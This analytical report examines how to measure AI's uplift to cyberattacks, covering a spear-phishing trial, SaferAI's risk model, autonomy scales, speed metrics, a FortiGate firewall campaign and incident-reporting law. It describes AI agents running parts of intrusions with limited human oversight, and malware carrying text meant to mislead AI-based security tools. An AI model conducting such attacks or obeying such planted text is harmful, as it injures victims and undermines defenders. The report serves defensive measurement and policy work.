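Neither attack counts nor tests of AI models show what the same attackers would have achieved without AI. The most direct way to measure the difference AI makes, called uplift, is an experiment that compares attacks that use AI with attacks that don't. The result depends on which attacks without AI the researchers choose for the comparison.

### A phishing trial with two possible answers

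In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to its recipients. They recruited 101 people through universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned them to four groups. They counted an email as successful if the recipient clicked its link.

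| Group | What the recipients got | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Ordinary spam, reworded so that email programs would accept it | 12% |
| Human expert | One invitation to join research projects, the same for the whole group | 54% |
| AI | An individual email, researched and written by AI | 54% |
| AI with a human check | The same, with corrections by a person where needed | 56% |

The AI's phishing emails were 4.5 times as successful as the control email and just as successful as the expert's. The first comparison applies to a criminal who would otherwise send ordinary spam, and the second to one who already writes persuasively. Many criminals are probably somewhere in between, but the trial had no group for them.

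The comparison with the expert isn't quite equal, because the AI researched each recipient while the expert wrote one email for everybody. An expert who had researched each person might have beaten the AI. Heiding and colleagues also expect that a single email would work less well on a group more varied than students and researchers.

The reported group sizes don't quite match the percentages. In a group of 25, 13 clicks would be 52% and 14 would be 56%, so 54% is impossible. This discrepancy of about one click matters less than the role of chance in such small groups. With about 25 people in a group, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 35% to 71% for the AI emails and 4% to 30% for the control spam. The AI emails clearly beat the spam. They tied with the expert's emails, but the true click rates could differ by 25 percentage points in either direction.

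AI's clearest advantage was saving labour. The researchers took about 34 minutes per person to research four targets and write the emails by hand. Correcting the AI's work took less than three minutes per email, and a fully automated email cost about four cents. But the expert's email did as well as the AI's without any individual research, so the saving matters mainly when the targets are too varied for one email to suit them all. Heiding and colleagues calculate that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable for large audiences, though the trial didn't measure profits.

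Real attacks differ from the trial in other ways. Someone who clicks a link has not yet given up a password. The participants had also told the researchers their field and where they studied or worked, which helped the AI find the right person. The model that wrote the emails, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is more than two years old.

Such trials are hard to run because they involve deceiving people. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) cites ethical concerns about testing emails on their actual targets, so it instead measures how suspicious the emails seem to other people. One group of participants saw three AI-written emails, and another saw three real phishing emails from an industry database. Each group also saw two harmless emails. Ratings are a weaker measure than clicks, since people look more carefully when asked to judge an email. The study also compares the AI-written emails with existing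 phishing, so it can't show how well a skilled writer with the same information would have done.

### How the human expert disappeared

Microsoft's yearly *Digital Defense Report* (2025) gave the AI's click rate as 54% "compared to 12% for standard attempts" and called this a 4.5-fold increase. It left out the expert's click rate, which was also 54%. The report credits the study only two sentences later, after a claim about profits, so readers could easily take the click rates for Microsoft's own measurements. That mistake is even easier to make with Microsoft's infographic *AI's double-edged influence* (2026), which repeats the figure and has an endnote attributing all data to Microsoft's incident response team unless otherwise stated.

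PC Gamer ran the headline "People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often than human ones". But the human expert's email did exactly as well as the AI's. On its web page for the same report, Microsoft describes AI-driven phishing as "three times more effective than traditional campaigns". These multiples don't mean much unless readers know what the "standard" or "traditional" emails were.

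### Why incident records aren't enough

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and extort them. The AI's uplift was 17 organisations if the criminal could not have attacked any of them without it, but seven if the criminal could have attacked ten of them anyway with rented tools. The records of the 17 attacks would be the same in both cases.

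Trends have the same problem. Heiding and colleagues cite FBI figures in which reported phishing rose from about 115,000 cases in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023. They call this an increase of over 200%, though it is about 160%. More importantly, nearly all of the rise came before 2023, too early for chatbots to have contributed much.

A flat trend doesn't prove that AI makes no difference either. Microsoft found that growth in ransomware attacks that encrypted the victim's files slowed from 102% in 2023–24 to 7% in 2024–25, while AI models were improving quickly. Microsoft credits better detection software for the slowdown. AI could have helped attackers a great deal in that period while defenders cancelled out the effect.

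### SaferAI's nine scenarios

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) try to estimate the missing comparison in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Murray and several co-authors worked at the research organisation SaferAI. The team would prefer controlled trials but considers some of them impossible, such as a realistic trial in which a state's best hackers attack a defence company.

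Their nine scenarios each combine a type of attacker, a target and a method. They range from an amateur who redirects invoice payments to a leading state that steals missile designs. For each one, they estimate the yearly harm in dollars:

expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

They make this estimate twice, first assuming that AI is no use to attackers and then for attackers with AI. The uplift is the second estimate divided by the first. The numbers below are invented.

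| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by | Share of the uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 | 20% |
| Attempts per attacker | 20 | 25 | 1.25 | 24% |
| Probability of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 | 51% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $210,000 | 1.05 | 5% |
| Expected harm | $20 million | $50.4 million | 2.52 | 100% |

Because the factors multiply, Murray and colleagues use logarithms to divide the credit among them. For example, the share for the probability of success is log 1.6 ÷ log 2.52, or about 51%. In their actual results, no single factor dominated in all nine scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main factor.

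This breakdown is more useful to a defender than a single score such as ARiES. If AI mainly brings in more attackers, a company should expect more attacks of the usual quality. If it mainly makes each attack more likely to succeed, the company's existing defences will fail more often.

### One scenario from start to finish

Murray and colleagues asked human experts to estimate the uplift for only one scenario, in which a ransomware gang of about ten people with about $1 million in resources attacks firms with 75 to 250 employees. The gang exploits a flaw in a public-facing web application, steals and encrypts the firm's data, and seeks an average ransom of around $100,000.

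Murray and colleagues first made a baseline estimate for the attack without AI. They drew on figures from police, government agencies, security companies and the press, mostly from the previous two or three years, and an outside expert reviewed the result. They divided the attack into ATT&CK tactics, such as getting into the network and moving through it, and assumed that the gang must succeed at every one. Small improvements at each step can therefore make a large difference to the whole attack. If an attack has five steps, raising the chance of success at each from 60% to 70% raises the chance that the whole attack succeeds from about 8% to about 17%.

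In the second step, Murray and colleagues connected these factors to AI capability using two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws that companies had paid people to report. Nine of the 43 security experts they approached took part. The experts imagined an AI that could solve a particular benchmark task and all the easier ones, and estimated what each factor would be if the gang had that AI. With ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, each expert made 50 estimates. For each estimate, they also gave the lowest and highest plausible values and their confidence that the true value was in between.

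The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and revised their numbers. Some thought AI would let a gang attack more often, because finding flaws and writing attack code take most of the gang's time. Others doubted that AI would bring many new people into ransomware, where the main barrier may not be technical. LockBit, for example, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. The experts also disagreed about whether an AI that is good at hacking would be good at negotiating a ransom.

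In the last step, a computer simulation picked one of the experts at random, drew a plausible value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplied the values. Repeating this many times produced a distribution of possible yearly losses instead of a single number.

The result was a large but very uncertain increase in harm. A few extreme simulations pulled the average up so far that at least three quarters of the simulations produced less harm than the average. Quoting only the average would therefore mislead readers about what the experts expected.

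### Estimates from simulated experts

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues replaced the human experts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model that played five experts with different backgrounds. They tested this method on the ransomware scenario. The AI's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The gap in the estimated increase in total harm could be more than tenfold. The results for the eight scenarios may therefore be too low, although a human expert checked them for implausible values.

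With the best AI of October 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in two: ransomware against large companies and spying by a leading state. One reason for the falls is that the simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The other is an artefact of the method. For quantities, the model calculates the average as

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

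Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline. This can lower the average even when the most likely number rises. Suppose the baseline for a gang's yearly attacks is most likely 2, with a range of 1 to 15 and an average of 4. If a simulated expert estimates that AI raises the most likely number to 2.5, with a range of only 1.5 to 3.5, the average falls to 2.5.

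The largest increase with October 2025 models was for phishing by amateurs. This fits the trial by Heiding, also an author of the report, in which AI had the largest advantage over poor emails. But neither benchmark tests persuasion, so the simulated experts had to infer a model's skill at phishing from its skill at hacking puzzles. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

### Weak baselines

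The baseline is hard to estimate because attackers publish little about their work, and mostly about their successes. Suppose police know of 50 successful attacks carried out without AI. The success rate was 10% if there were 500 attempts, but only 1% if there were 5,000. The harm is the same in both cases, but AI could raise the success rate at most tenfold in the first and a hundredfold in the second. Miscounting failed attacks could therefore distort the estimate of AI's uplift even if the estimate of total harm without AI was perfect.

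Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can use everything an AI model can do, whatever its safeguards, and they leave out any improvement in defences. Both choices make the harm look greater, while the cautious simulated experts make it look smaller. Nobody can tell from the study's model which effect is larger, and Murray and colleagues advise against using its exact numbers for decisions.

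They argue that publishing numbers is still worthwhile because it shows experts exactly where they disagree. This is convincing for the ransomware scenario, where experts can agree that "AI will increase ransomware" while disagreeing about whether a lack of technical skill is what keeps people out of the business. Separate estimates for each factor make that disagreement visible.

### From estimates to thresholds

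Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, want instead to help companies and governments decide when an AI model makes cyber risk intolerable. Their review of AI companies' own danger thresholds shows that the companies also disagree about what to compare an AI's help with. Amazon's threshold refers to help beyond "other publicly available research or tools". Meta compares the cost of an AI attack with the price of criminal services on the black market. The start-up Magic asks, among other things, whether a model makes it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to find unknown flaws.

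A model could pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a model that cut an expert's cost of finding a flaw from $10,000 to $1,000 would meet Magic's condition, but it would save criminals nothing if they could already buy such a flaw on the black market for $1,000.

Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks, which link uncertain statements by probabilities and update them as evidence arrives. Suppose analysts think there is a 30% chance that a new model would substantially help phishing gangs. They expect 80% of models that would help to pass a certain test, and 20% of those that wouldn't. If the model passes, the probability that it would help rises to

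(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 63%

A full network contains many such links. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the approach with AI-assisted phishing, but they don't propose a definitive threshold.

SaferAI's model is also a Bayesian network, so the two projects differ more in their inputs than in their mathematics. For SaferAI, Murray and colleagues predict harm from benchmark scores, while Jackson and colleagues want to combine benchmarks with other evidence, such as adversarial tests and information about real threats, and to keep updating the result. Their approach is better suited to a subject in which new cases appear every month, but SaferAI's provides complete estimates that others can criticise.

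Both depend on judgement. If 60% of unhelpful models would also pass the test in the example, rather than 20%, the result falls from 63% to 36%, and analysts may have little data for choosing between the two assumptions. Evidence from real attacks needs care too. Jackson and colleagues repeat Anthropic's estimate that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work in the GTG-1002 campaign. Outsiders can't recalculate that estimate, and putting it into a network would not make it more reliable.

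Anyone setting a threshold must also decide how to treat uncertainty. Suppose a government sets a limit of $50 million in expected yearly harm. The simulations for one model average $60 million, but three quarters of them are below $50 million. The model exceeds the limit on average, though it would most likely cause less harm than the limit allows. This is a realistic problem, since the human experts' ransomware estimate is lopsided in the same way.

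### Could later attacks prove the estimates wrong?

Murray and colleagues mostly report checks that compare the AI's estimates with the human experts' and each expert's estimates with the group's. They acknowledge that all the experts might be far from the true value, so agreement would not show that the estimates were right.

The events of 2026 offer a better test. The strongest models can now do far more than those of October 2025, which solved about half of Cybench. Researchers could compare the harm the experts expected from more capable AI with small firms' actual ransomware losses if someone had counted those losses consistently.

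Even if a prediction exactly matched the number of successful attacks, it would not confirm the estimate of AI's uplift. A prediction of 200 attacks could come from a baseline of 100 that AI doubles. If the true baseline was 50 and AI quadrupled it, the prediction would still be correct, but the estimated multiplier would be half the true one. Researchers can check the predicted total against later attacks, but they can't check the baseline because they can no longer observe a world without AI. They can still measure AI's effect on individual steps in trials like Heiding's, where they control who uses AI.

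## What would a common metric have to record?

Comparing forecasts with later attacks, or one year's attacks with the next, requires records that contain the same details each time. No standard list of these details exists, but companies and researchers who have tried to measure AI-enabled attacks tend to ask what a figure counts, where the attacker used AI, and how much the AI did alone. They also ask how fast, widespread, costly and new the attack was, what it achieved, and how good the evidence of AI use is.

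### Unit of count and denominator

Sophos' *A double-edged bleeding edge* proposes categories for AI threats and explains why it matters what a metric counts. Sophos argues that a claim that AI-related incidents are "up 300%" is meaningless if it mixes phishing emails written by a chatbot with programming agents that accidentally install harmful code in their own company's products. It therefore separates attacks that use AI from attacks on AI systems.

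The security company Arctic Wolf counted files. Between February 2025 and February 2026, its rules for spotting AI-related code matched more than 22,000 files in malware collections. That is good evidence that attackers often write malware with AI, but it can't be converted into a number of attacks, because one attack may use dozens of files and some files never reach a victim.

Reports also confuse shares with growth rates. In February, CrowdStrike (2026) announced that attackers had exploited 42% of vulnerabilities before public disclosure. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) reports that such exploitation had risen by 42%. Both figures probably refer to the same statistic.

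The rule for what to count can change too. CrowdStrike's yearly threat hunting report used to count only intrusions with a person at the keyboard, but the 2026 edition also includes automated attacks. The change makes sense because the old rule would have left out many attacks by AI agents, but the new total isn't comparable with earlier ones.

### Stages

An attacker may use AI differently at different stages. Sophos puts the attack on Mexican government systems in two of its categories, because the attacker had AI models write scripts and also let an agent carry out parts of the intrusion. A single label for the whole attack would leave out one of these uses. Investigators could use ATT&CK's tactics to name the stages, but they would still have to note whether the AI advised, wrote or acted at each one.

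Abid and Nanda (2025), in *Quantifying AI Impact in Post-Compromise Incident Response*, propose recording when AI enters an attack:

time to AI use = time of first malicious prompt − time of break-in

They rate a result under 30 minutes as low risk, because fast attacks are noisier and easier to detect, and a result over 60 minutes as high risk. The measure suits attacks in which an intruder takes over a company's own AI assistant, as in both simulated cases they tested. It fails when a criminal uses a chatbot to write the phishing email that leads to the break-in. The AI use then comes before the break-in, so the result is negative and the attack counts as low risk.

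### Autonomy

Recorded Future's *AI Malware* has a five-level scale called the AI Malware Maturity Model, or AIM3. The company, which sells threat intelligence, applied it to cases up to late 2025.

| Level | What attackers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Experimenting | Build prototypes | PromptLock, ransomware from an academic project |
| 2. Adopting | Use AI for familiar tasks, such as writing phishing emails or code | OSSTUN, a tool that a state-sponsored group developed with Gemini |
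| 3. Optimizing | Build AI into the attack itself | LAMEHUG, which asks a model for commands while it runs |
| 4. Transforming | Use AI frameworks that plan several steps, with a person involved | GTG-1002's spying campaign |
| 5. Scaling | Run whole campaigns with AI agents and no human oversight | None |

The AIM3 levels combine autonomy with how seriously attackers use the AI, so a higher level doesn't always mean that the AI does more by itself. PROMPTFLUX, a program that has Gemini rewrite its code, is at Level 1 because it was an experiment. FRUITSHELL is at Level 2 because it contains text meant to mislead AI-based security tools, although no AI helps it to attack.

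The top level may also no longer be empty. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise stated that there was no known real attack that a general-purpose AI had conducted from start to finish. Coker (2026), in *Microsoft*, reports that by October Microsoft was describing a shift towards fully autonomous attacks and gave the JadePuffer campaign, identified in July, as an example. In another case, attackers used two previously unknown flaws to enter a system at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a volunteer organisation. AI agents ran the rest of the attack, according to DIVD's account, cited by Columbus (2026) in *AI agents are making breakout time obsolete*. An attack like this could be at Level 5 after the break-in but at a lower level before it.

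Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, adapted the levels of self-driving cars to AI tools for security testers. The levels run from 0, for a person with no tools, to 5, for an AI that handles every task in all conditions. At Level 3, the AI can carry out complete attack sequences in well-defined situations but needs a person for unusual ones. Mayoral-Vilches holds that a tool can't be Level 5 if a person can veto its actions at any point, and can't be above Level 3 if it requires a person's approval. GTG-1002's operators had to approve the main steps, so their campaign would be Level 3 at most, compared with Level 4 on AIM3. The scale also fits criminal use badly because Level 4 tools differ from Level 3 tools mainly in suggesting repairs.

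*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) places 39 of 47 offensive AI systems at "Level 3" autonomy and describes offensive systems as largely operating without human approval. Under Mayoral-Vilches's definition, however, Level 3 tools still depend on people. A record of a system's autonomy level would therefore have to name the scale as well as the number.

Sophos names its categories instead of numbering them. In "AI-generated" attacks, a person takes over once the AI has produced something. In "AI-augmented" ones, the AI contributes while the attack is under way, for example by cloning a voice during a call. In "AI-orchestrated" ones, a person sets a goal and an agent carries out the steps. These categories are easier to apply than five or six levels, but "AI-orchestrated" covers both an agent that runs a whole attack and one that takes over after a person has broken in.

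*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) uses the simplest test, excluding any system in which a person authorises each action against each target. People who could see the attacker's side would probably agree more easily on this yes-or-no question than on a level of autonomy. But the test does not distinguish a chatbot that only gives advice from an agent that does all the work and waits for approval before each command.

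Autonomy can also be a percentage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats Anthropic's estimate for GTG-1002 as 80–90% of the "effort", where Anthropic wrote "tactical work". Abid and Nanda at least define what they count:

AI share = actions carried out with AI ÷ all the attacker's actions

Abid and Nanda's rules for counting actions are sensible. Retries of an action in the same sequence count once, actions without confirmed AI use count as conventional, and investigators who are still unsure should report a range. The ratings are less sensible. They label AI's share of the actions "Good" if it is up to 1 and "Poor" if it is above 2, but a share can't exceed 1, so an attack that AI carried out entirely would be rated "Good". Abid and Nanda also warn against reading the share alone. Their simulated cases scored 0.75 and 0.89, but in the first AI mainly wrote phishing emails, while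 in the second a former contractor used it to process confidential legal documents.

### Speed

Security companies time different parts of an attack. CrowdStrike's August threat hunting report (CrowdStrike, 2026) gives newer figures than its February ones, and *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives figures from Mandiant, Google's security company.

| Measure | From | To | Latest value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
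| Breakout time | Break-in | Move to another computer | 29 minutes on average, 27 seconds at the fastest (2025) | CrowdStrike |
| Hand-off time | Break-in by one group | Transfer of access to another group | 22 seconds, median (2025) | Kutscher |
| Time to exploit | Release of a fix | Exploitation of the flaw | −7 days, average (2025) | Kutscher |
| Use of public attack code | Publication of the code | Exploitation of the flaw | Within 48 hours in 88% of cases (January–June 2026) | CrowdStrike |
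| Time to theft | Break-in | Removal of data | 72 minutes in the fastest cases (2026 report) | Columbus |
| Dwell time | Break-in | Detection | 14 days, median (2025) | Kutscher |

Breakout time is the best known of these. When CrowdStrike introduced it in 2018, the average was 1 hour and 58 minutes. The average fell to 48 minutes in the 2025 report and 29 minutes in the 2026 report. CrowdStrike calls the latest change a 65% increase in speed, which is equivalent to a 40% reduction in time. The measure is useful to defenders because it shows how long they have to isolate the first computer before the intruder moves to another. It doesn't apply to an intruder who takes over an online account and copies the data from there, because that intruder never has to move to another computer.

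A few extreme values can make an average misleading. A time to exploit of −7 days means that, on average, attackers exploited flaws a week before a fix came out, and Kutscher concludes that this happens routinely. But the average would also be −7 days if attackers exploited nine flaws five days after the fix and a tenth 115 days before it. CrowdStrike's 88% has a different problem, because it is a share of observed exploitation rather than of flaws. In the first day after the disclosure of one Linux flaw in April, about 94% of the events CrowdStrike saw were related to testing with the public code.

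### Why a faster attack isn't evidence of AI

CrowdStrike's changing account of the 27-second breakout shows the difficulty. In February the company presented it as part of how AI was speeding up attacks, and its head of counter adversary operations, Adam Meyers, called breakout time "the clearest signal of how intrusion has changed". In September its chief executive, George Kurtz, said he had been wrong to call the record machine speed: "This was human speed with better tools." He also declared breakout time over.

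Attackers can also get faster by cooperating. The median hand-off time between criminal groups fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher explains that the first group now often installs the second group's malware or connections during the original break-in. Mandiant saw attackers using AI to speed up their work, but it doesn't consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

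Attackers were already taking less time to exploit flaws before frontier AI models existed, according to CrowdStrike, which expects AI to shorten that time further. The average time to exploit was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

AI-enabled attacks can also be slow by comparison. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* that Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, described an attacker who used AI agents to break into a company's network in under ten hours. That is several times longer than the 72 minutes in the table, though the two measurements may end at different points in an attack. Unit 42 found the case striking because the same work would normally have taken weeks. Judging AI's effect on speed therefore requires knowing how long the same job takes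 without AI.

Quick responses that fit the situation are better evidence of AI than a high command rate. Meyers told Columbus that people at keyboards issue dozens of commands an hour and AI agents about 1,500, but ordinary scripts are fast too. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, described an agent that completed an attack on a honeypot in under 13 minutes. It reacted to the decoy's output in less than half a second and made no syntax errors in 94 logged events.

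CrowdStrike hasn't decided what should replace breakout time. DIVD reported that it took 19 minutes to detect its September attack, 19 hours to mount a first response and another nine hours to contain it. A single total of about 28 hours would not show that detection was quick and that most of the delay came afterwards, while volunteers planned their response and assembled in person. If records contained the time of each event, analysts could calculate any interval they needed, including ones not yet defined.

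### Scale and cost

The measured scale of an attack also depends on the unit counted. CrowdStrike traced one attacker who compromised at least 15 Argentine healthcare organisations and took data from at least one. An analyst could record this as one campaign, at least 15 break-ins or at least one confirmed theft. A count of campaigns can also stay flat while attacks change. SiliconANGLE reports that CrowdStrike attributed a plateau in its figures to attackers putting their time into fewer, more complex campaigns.

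Attackers' costs are harder to observe. AI companies publish prices, and tests like Zero Energy show what a successful run costs at those prices, but a criminal may not pay them. In May, an intruder took over a cloud account and sent nearly 200,000 requests to the provider's AI models in two minutes. The provider bills the account's owner for such requests, so the AI costs the attacker almost nothing.

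Cost per victim also depends on how often an attacker reuses the same tools. Suppose building a set of tools with AI costs $3,000 and using them on each victim costs $1. With 60 victims, the attack costs $51 per victim, and with 600 it costs $6. A common metric would have to record the cost of building the tools separately from the cost of using them, and include the attacker's own time, which AI may reduce more than anything else.

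### Novelty and outcome

An attack can be new because of the flaw it exploits, the technique it uses or the way it combines known techniques. Coker reports that Microsoft wrote of AI's effect on speed and scale that "none of these represent new attack methods". According to United States Cybersecurity Magazine (2026), Google found an exploit for a previously unknown flaw and argues that it was the first developed with AI. Both statements can be true because attackers can exploit a new flaw with a familiar technique.

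Claims to be first need the same care. Recorded Future counted four "first-ever" announcements about AI malware or attacks between July and November 2025. They referred to different kinds of firsts, and one was about PromptLock, the academic prototype.

To record an attack's outcome, investigators have to say how far the attacker got, since breaking in, stealing passwords and locking files are different degrees of success. Some outcomes are unknown for months. The median spying case that Mandiant investigated in 2025 went undetected for 122 days, so a record made when an attack is discovered may have to be revised. One stage of an attack can also get faster while intruders stay longer overall. Mandiant's median dwell time for all cases rose from 11 days to 14 in the same year that hand-offs became almost immediate.

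### Confidence in the evidence of AI use

A common metric would need separate confidence ratings for whether AI was used in an attack, what it did and who used it, because investigators can be certain of one and unsure of another. For example, there is little doubt that LAMEHUG queries an AI model, but Ukraine's computer emergency team attributes it to the Russian group APT28 with only moderate confidence.

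Abid and Nanda would measure the evidence itself:

forensic coverage = AI-related records recovered ÷ AI-related records needed to reconstruct the attack

The records include prompts, responses, the model's version and the times of requests. A low result means that much of the account of the AI's role is guesswork. Another measure, the share of the attacker's AI activity that the victim's systems detected, is practical only in a simulation, because the total in a real attack includes an unknown amount of undetected activity.

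### The February 2026 campaign

The attack that GAO cites from February 2026 shows how much of such a record investigators can fill in. The original account is *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), by AWS, Amazon's cloud computing company. FortiGate devices are firewalls, which control the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. A Russian-speaking attacker, probably one person or a small group seeking money, got into more than 600 of them in over 55 countries. GAO's summary reduces this to "several devices".

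AWS knows a lot about the attacker because the attacker left plans, victims' data and source code unprotected on a public server. CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries* describes further details from an analysis of the server by someone other than AWS.

| Item | What the public accounts contain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of count | Devices; some organisations had several | Observed, but the number of organisations is blank |
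| Denominator | No total of devices tried | Blank |
| Stages | AI helped with planning, tools, commands and reports, and with one attempt to get further into a network | Mostly observed in the attacker's files |
| Autonomy | A person used AI as an assistant; some settings let it run attack tools without asking | Inferred |
| Speed | The campaign ran from 11 January to 18 February | Dates observed; times of individual steps blank |
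| Scale | More than 600 devices in over 55 countries | Observed, as a minimum |
| Cost | Nothing | Blank |
| Novelty | Weak passwords, known techniques and no use of flaws in FortiGate devices | Observed |
| Outcome | Complete password databases from some victims, and attempts to reach backups | Observed; financial losses blank |
| Confidence | Attack plans written by AI, and code in a style typical of AI | Strong for AI use overall, weaker for individual programs |

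The missing denominator is the most serious gap. The analysis that CyberInsider describes found that one part of the attacker's system had processed 2,516 targets in 106 countries. Those targets were networks that the attacker tried to enter with settings already stolen from firewalls. The figure therefore measures a later step, and dividing 600 by 2,516 to get 24% would not give a success rate. It also isn't clear why this analysis found so many more countries than AWS did.

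Autonomy is also uncertain, because the settings show that the AI had permission to run certain tools on its own, but not how often it did. On Sophos's scale, the campaign could be "AI-generated" if the attacker mostly ran programs that AI had written, or partly "AI-orchestrated" if the AI often ran tools on its own.

The dates don't show how quickly the attacker broke into each device either. Six hundred devices in 39 days is about 15 a day, but that is an average over the whole campaign. The attacker may have entered a hundred in one night and none for the rest of the week.

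AWS also infers that the attacker would previously have needed a much larger and more skilled team. This judgement about uplift is plausible because the attacker's notes record repeated failures whenever a target differed from the AI's plan. AWS rates the attacker's skill as "low-to-medium", which GAO summarised as "low-skill".

### One score or several measures?

An analyst who has hundreds of cases and time to investigate ten has to rank them, and separate measures don't provide a ranking. If one attack was faster and another reached more victims, the analyst has to decide which matters more. Without a common formula, each analyst will still combine the measures, but with private weights that may change from case to case. A published score makes the weights visible and applies the same ones to every case. It also prevents a company from quoting whichever of nine measures looks best that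 year.

But a total can hide what is unusual about a case. AWS rated the February campaign's scale as "broad" and its depth inside victims' networks as "shallow". Averaging the two would make it look like an ordinary attack of medium scale and depth, which would call for different defences. Columbus similarly finds that none of the competing measures of speed alone shows whether a security team can stop an attack in time.

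Missing information also makes a combined score unreliable. Suppose a score adds five items worth up to 10 points each, and a campaign gets 9 for scale, 1 for novelty and 5 for outcome, while autonomy and cost are unknown. The total is 15 out of 50 if the unknown items count as zero, and 25 if they are filled in with the average of the other three. The true total could be anything from 15 to 35. Counting unknown items as zero could therefore make an attack appear less serious because investigators knew less about it.

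As a partial compromise, Sophos intends its categories to give defenders a quick label when an incident comes in, with a more detailed classification to follow. The same order would work for a score, as long as the separate measures stayed available, as CVSS's inputs do. An insurer could then give most weight to outcome and a police force to scale, using the same records. They couldn't do this with only the total, because they couldn't work out the separate measures from it.

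## Who would collect the figures, and who might distort them?

Five groups hold the evidence about AI-enabled attacks, and they have different duties to disclose it.

| Holder | What it holds | What it usually has to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | Logs and costs of their own attacks | Breaches of personal data, or disruption of essential services, depending on the country |
| Incident responders | Evidence from many victims | Nothing, since their findings belong to their clients |
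| Insurers | Claims, losses and often the responders' reports | Financial totals, to insurance regulators |
| AI companies | Logs of what users asked their models to do | The most serious incidents, in California and the EU |
| Governments | Victims' reports, police files and intelligence | What their own laws require, with exceptions for secrecy |

For a single attack, the responder may know how the intruder moved through the network, the AI company may know what the intruder asked for, and the insurer may know how much the attack cost. They generally don't have to combine their records. Several of the experts GAO consulted named insufficient data sharing and fragmented regulation as key challenges for defenders.

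### What victims report

On 9 November 2026, CISA released a new form for reporting cyber incidents to the US government. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) describes questions on the form about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider, and other questions that use ATT&CK's terms. The article mentions no question about AI.

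A victim could still record AI use, because ATT&CK has entries for attackers who obtain AI tools or generate content. But if a report lacks those entries, a reader can't tell whether the investigators ruled out AI, never looked for it or didn't know the entries existed. Asking whether the attacker used AI, with the answers "yes", "no" and "unknown", would separate at least some of these cases.

Only federal civilian agencies currently have to report incidents to CISA. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will also require companies in sectors such as energy and banking to report a serious incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA estimates that the proposed rule would cover more than 300,000 organisations, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2024). CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule and sent a draft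 to the White House a year later. The draft was not public when the law firm Wiley described the White House review in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*.

The version of the rule that CISA proposed in 2024 lists many details to report, such as the flaws and techniques the attacker used, the defences in place, the dates and the damage. AI use isn't on the list. However, CISA could also require other data through its online form, which might let it add a question about AI without rewriting the rule. It would have to add that question separately from the new form, because CIRCIA reports will have their own questions, according to CISA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025).

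The proposal would also make companies keep, for at least two years, any logs, malware samples and investigators' reports they have. This could help with counting AI use, which investigators may not recognise within 72 hours. If detection methods improved, researchers with access could re-examine a sample of old cases and correct the earlier figures.

CIRCIA's figures would still cover only some attacks. The proposed rule exempts small businesses unless they meet criteria for their sector, so the small accounting firm described earlier would probably not have to report.

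Some attacks could also be counted more than once. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) explains that companies may skip the CISA report if they have already given another federal agency substantially similar information, but the proposal didn't identify any existing rule that qualifies. A hospital might therefore report one attack to CISA, to health regulators and to investors. Anyone adding up the reports would need a way to tell when they describe the same attack.

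The European Union's NIS2 directive has similar deadlines for organisations in important sectors. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and normally a final report a month after that. They have to indicate whether they suspect a malicious act and later describe the probable threat or root cause, but the directive doesn't specifically require them to report AI use. EU member states receive the reports, so only some countries might add a question about AI.

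### What AI companies report

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, which it defines by the computing power used in training, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. The penalty can reach $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review.

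Developers would have to report very few cyberattacks under California's SB 53 (2025). A cyberattack by a model counts as a catastrophic risk only if a single incident could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and some harm must result before the developer has to report the attack as an incident.

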